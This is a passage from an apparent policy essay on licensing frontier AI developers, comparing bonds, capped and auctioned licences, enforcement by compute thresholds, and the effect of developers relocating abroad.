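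The objection is strongest against a cap on the number of licences. At a discount rate of 10%, a licence is worth $2.6 billion only if it brings its holder $260 million a year in rents. Five such licences would cost customers $1.3 billion a year, while five $2.6 billion bonds would cost those who post them $650 million a year. Much of the $1.3 billion would be a transfer from customers to shareholders rather than waste. A cap would also leave the country with few developers, and each would be harder to shut down.

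An uncapped licence with a bond avoids most of this. Paperwork and audits still add a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a small company, so the regulator should exempt developers below the spending threshold. But in 2026 several unlicensed developers were only months behind the leaders, so the exemption would leave a growing number of capable models outside the scheme.

AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also doubts that a government could enforce licences. It gives the example of a model trained on 384 chips for 60 days. At the hourly prices it quotes, the computing would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million, which many organisations could afford. Even at full speed, those chips could have done about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use as their threshold. Training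 runs above that threshold are much harder to hide or finance. The objection will become stronger as smaller models improve.

Licensing also gives the government a way to press developers for unrelated concessions, such as censoring a model or hiring a politician's friends. A fixed list of breaches, open hearings and an independent court reduce this danger. They would also protect developers better than the procedure that produced the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The government already has considerable informal power over developers, and a clear law could limit it.

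Another worry is that too few organisations would evaluate models. AI as Normal Technology favours having a varied group of academics, companies and charities develop and evaluate advanced models. The scheme could let several approved organisations carry out audits. The regulator would assign them to developers, because developers would probably choose lenient auditors.

### Moving abroad

A developer could move its laboratories abroad to avoid a strict law, but it would gain little if it still needed a licence to sell at home. New York's law, for instance, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a company that trained its models elsewhere would still have to comply if it wanted customers in New York. A country with a large market can therefore regulate developers that work abroad, although its inspectors will find it harder to visit them.

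A small country has less power to require a large bond. Suppose it provides 2% of the company's $65 billion revenue, or $1.3 billion, on which the company makes a 10% profit of $130 million a year. Tying up $2.6 billion in a bond would cost the company the same amount each year, so it might well withdraw from the country. If the country instead asked for 4% of local revenue, the bond would be only $52 million, too small to deter a violation that gained the company $200 million worldwide.

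If small countries each required their own bond, a company might have to post the full amount in each of 20 countries, or the countries might compete to require the smallest bond. They could avoid this by jointly recognising one bond, held in one place, that any of their courts could draw on after an agreed procedure.

Relocation would do more harm if the developer also gave up its customers at home. A developer might do this if it expected to build an extremely valuable system and wanted to avoid inspection until the system was built. Export controls on advanced chips would make such a move harder, but a bond would not stop it, because the developer could close its business in an orderly way and get the money back.

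### Auctioned, uncapped and non-transferable licences

The government could sell a capped number of licences, give them away, issue an unlimited number or forbid holders from selling them. The choice affects what a holder stands to lose and who pays for it.

| Version | What the holder loses on revocation | Who gains from scarcity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, auctioned and saleable | The resale value | The government | High prices, and winners may borrow heavily |
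| Capped, free and saleable | The resale value | The first holders | High prices, and a windfall for incumbents |
| Uncapped and saleable | Roughly what it costs to qualify again | Nobody | The stake may be small |
| Uncapped and non-transferable, with a bond | The bond, and earnings during any ban | Nobody | Developers must tie up cash |

An uncapped licence can still have some resale value if qualifying takes a long time. If approval takes six months and costs $50 million, a newcomer that could earn $100 million a month might pay up to $650 million to start at once. The regulator could easily destroy this value by speeding up approvals, which would otherwise be a good thing.

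*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers submit models for approval and the regulator rewards those that comply better than their rivals' models. Every developer bears the cost of its bid whether or not it wins (an "all-pay" auction). In the paper's experiments, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. Unlike a bond, the reward gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum standard. But the regulator must measure safety well enough to rank the models, and a developer that can fake a pass can presumably also fake a high score.

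An uncapped, non-transferable licence with a bond seems the best of these versions for frontier AI. The regulator can set the stake without making AI more expensive for customers, and can take part of it without shutting down any operations. Owners can't avoid a penalty by selling the licence on its own. A profitable developer would also lose a great deal if the regulator blocked its new releases, even though it couldn't sell its licence.
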